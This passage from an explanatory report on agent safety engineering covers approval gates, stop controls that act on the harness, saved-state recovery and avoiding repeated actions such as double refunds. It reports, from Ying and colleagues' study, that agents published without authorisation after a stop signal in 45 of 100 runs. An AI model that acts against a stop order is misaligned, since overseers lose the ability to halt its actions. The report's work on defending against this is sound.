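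An approval gate on the delete tool doesn't stop an agent from deleting files if it can also run any command on the computer, so the operator has to restrict those commands too. Every approval also takes a person's time, and people who approve a hundred harmless requests may stop reading them. Operators can reduce this by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse and by grouping similar requests. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, describes the job as knowing when to be deterministic and when to be probabilistic, and deleting files seems a clear case for being deterministic.

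### A stop control that works mid-task

A typed "stop" may have to wait for the harness to deliver it, as perhaps happened in the OpenClaw incident, so a reliable control acts on the harness directly. It blocks further tool calls, ends any running command and cancels the model's current response.

Operators may have to prepare when the task starts if they want to be able to cancel a response later. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, its API can cancel only responses that the developer created in background mode. Cancelling the response also doesn't end a program that the agent has already started on the user's machine.

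A stop order can also fail if it is kept only as text. In the software-release task that Ying and colleagues used, agents published without authorisation after a stop signal in 45 of the 100 runs where this was possible. The rules were missing from the context in half of those 100 runs.

No experiment here compares stop controls, so the case for a direct one rests on the incident, this result and how harnesses work. A sudden stop can leave a task half finished, with only some files moved, or interrupt a program while it is saving data. To recover safely, the operator needs a record of what the agent had already done.

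### Restarting from saved state

A good record covers the user's rules, the approvals given, the actions completed and the work still to do. The complete history is also useful, because details left out of a summary can't be recovered from it. The service described in Anthropic's *context editing* makes that history easy to keep, since the server removes old material before the model receives it and the developer's own copy stays complete.

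Simply giving the agent access to the old history is less promising. It brought no clear benefit in Salle and colleagues' runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. There were so few runs that the drop may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that an agent will reliably look up what it has lost. The harness itself should put the rules back into the context on restart.

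Restarting can also repeat an action. If an agent issues a refund and crashes before recording it, a new session would find no record and might pay the customer twice. Jarmak describes a standard solution in which the harness records the intended action with a unique number before carrying it out. After a crash, the harness retries with the same number, and the payment service returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service doesn't support this, somebody has to check whether the payment went through.

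Jarmak recommends testing recovery by killing the process at five points, from before the work begins to after it is complete. The most important point is after the agent acts but before the action is recorded. These methods come from long experience with other distributed software, but there is little evidence on how often they prevent harm from language-model agents. They take considerable engineering, and stored histories may contain private data that the operator has to protect. The saved copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. In one incident Jarmak discusses, the same agent could access both a database and the data needed to recover it.
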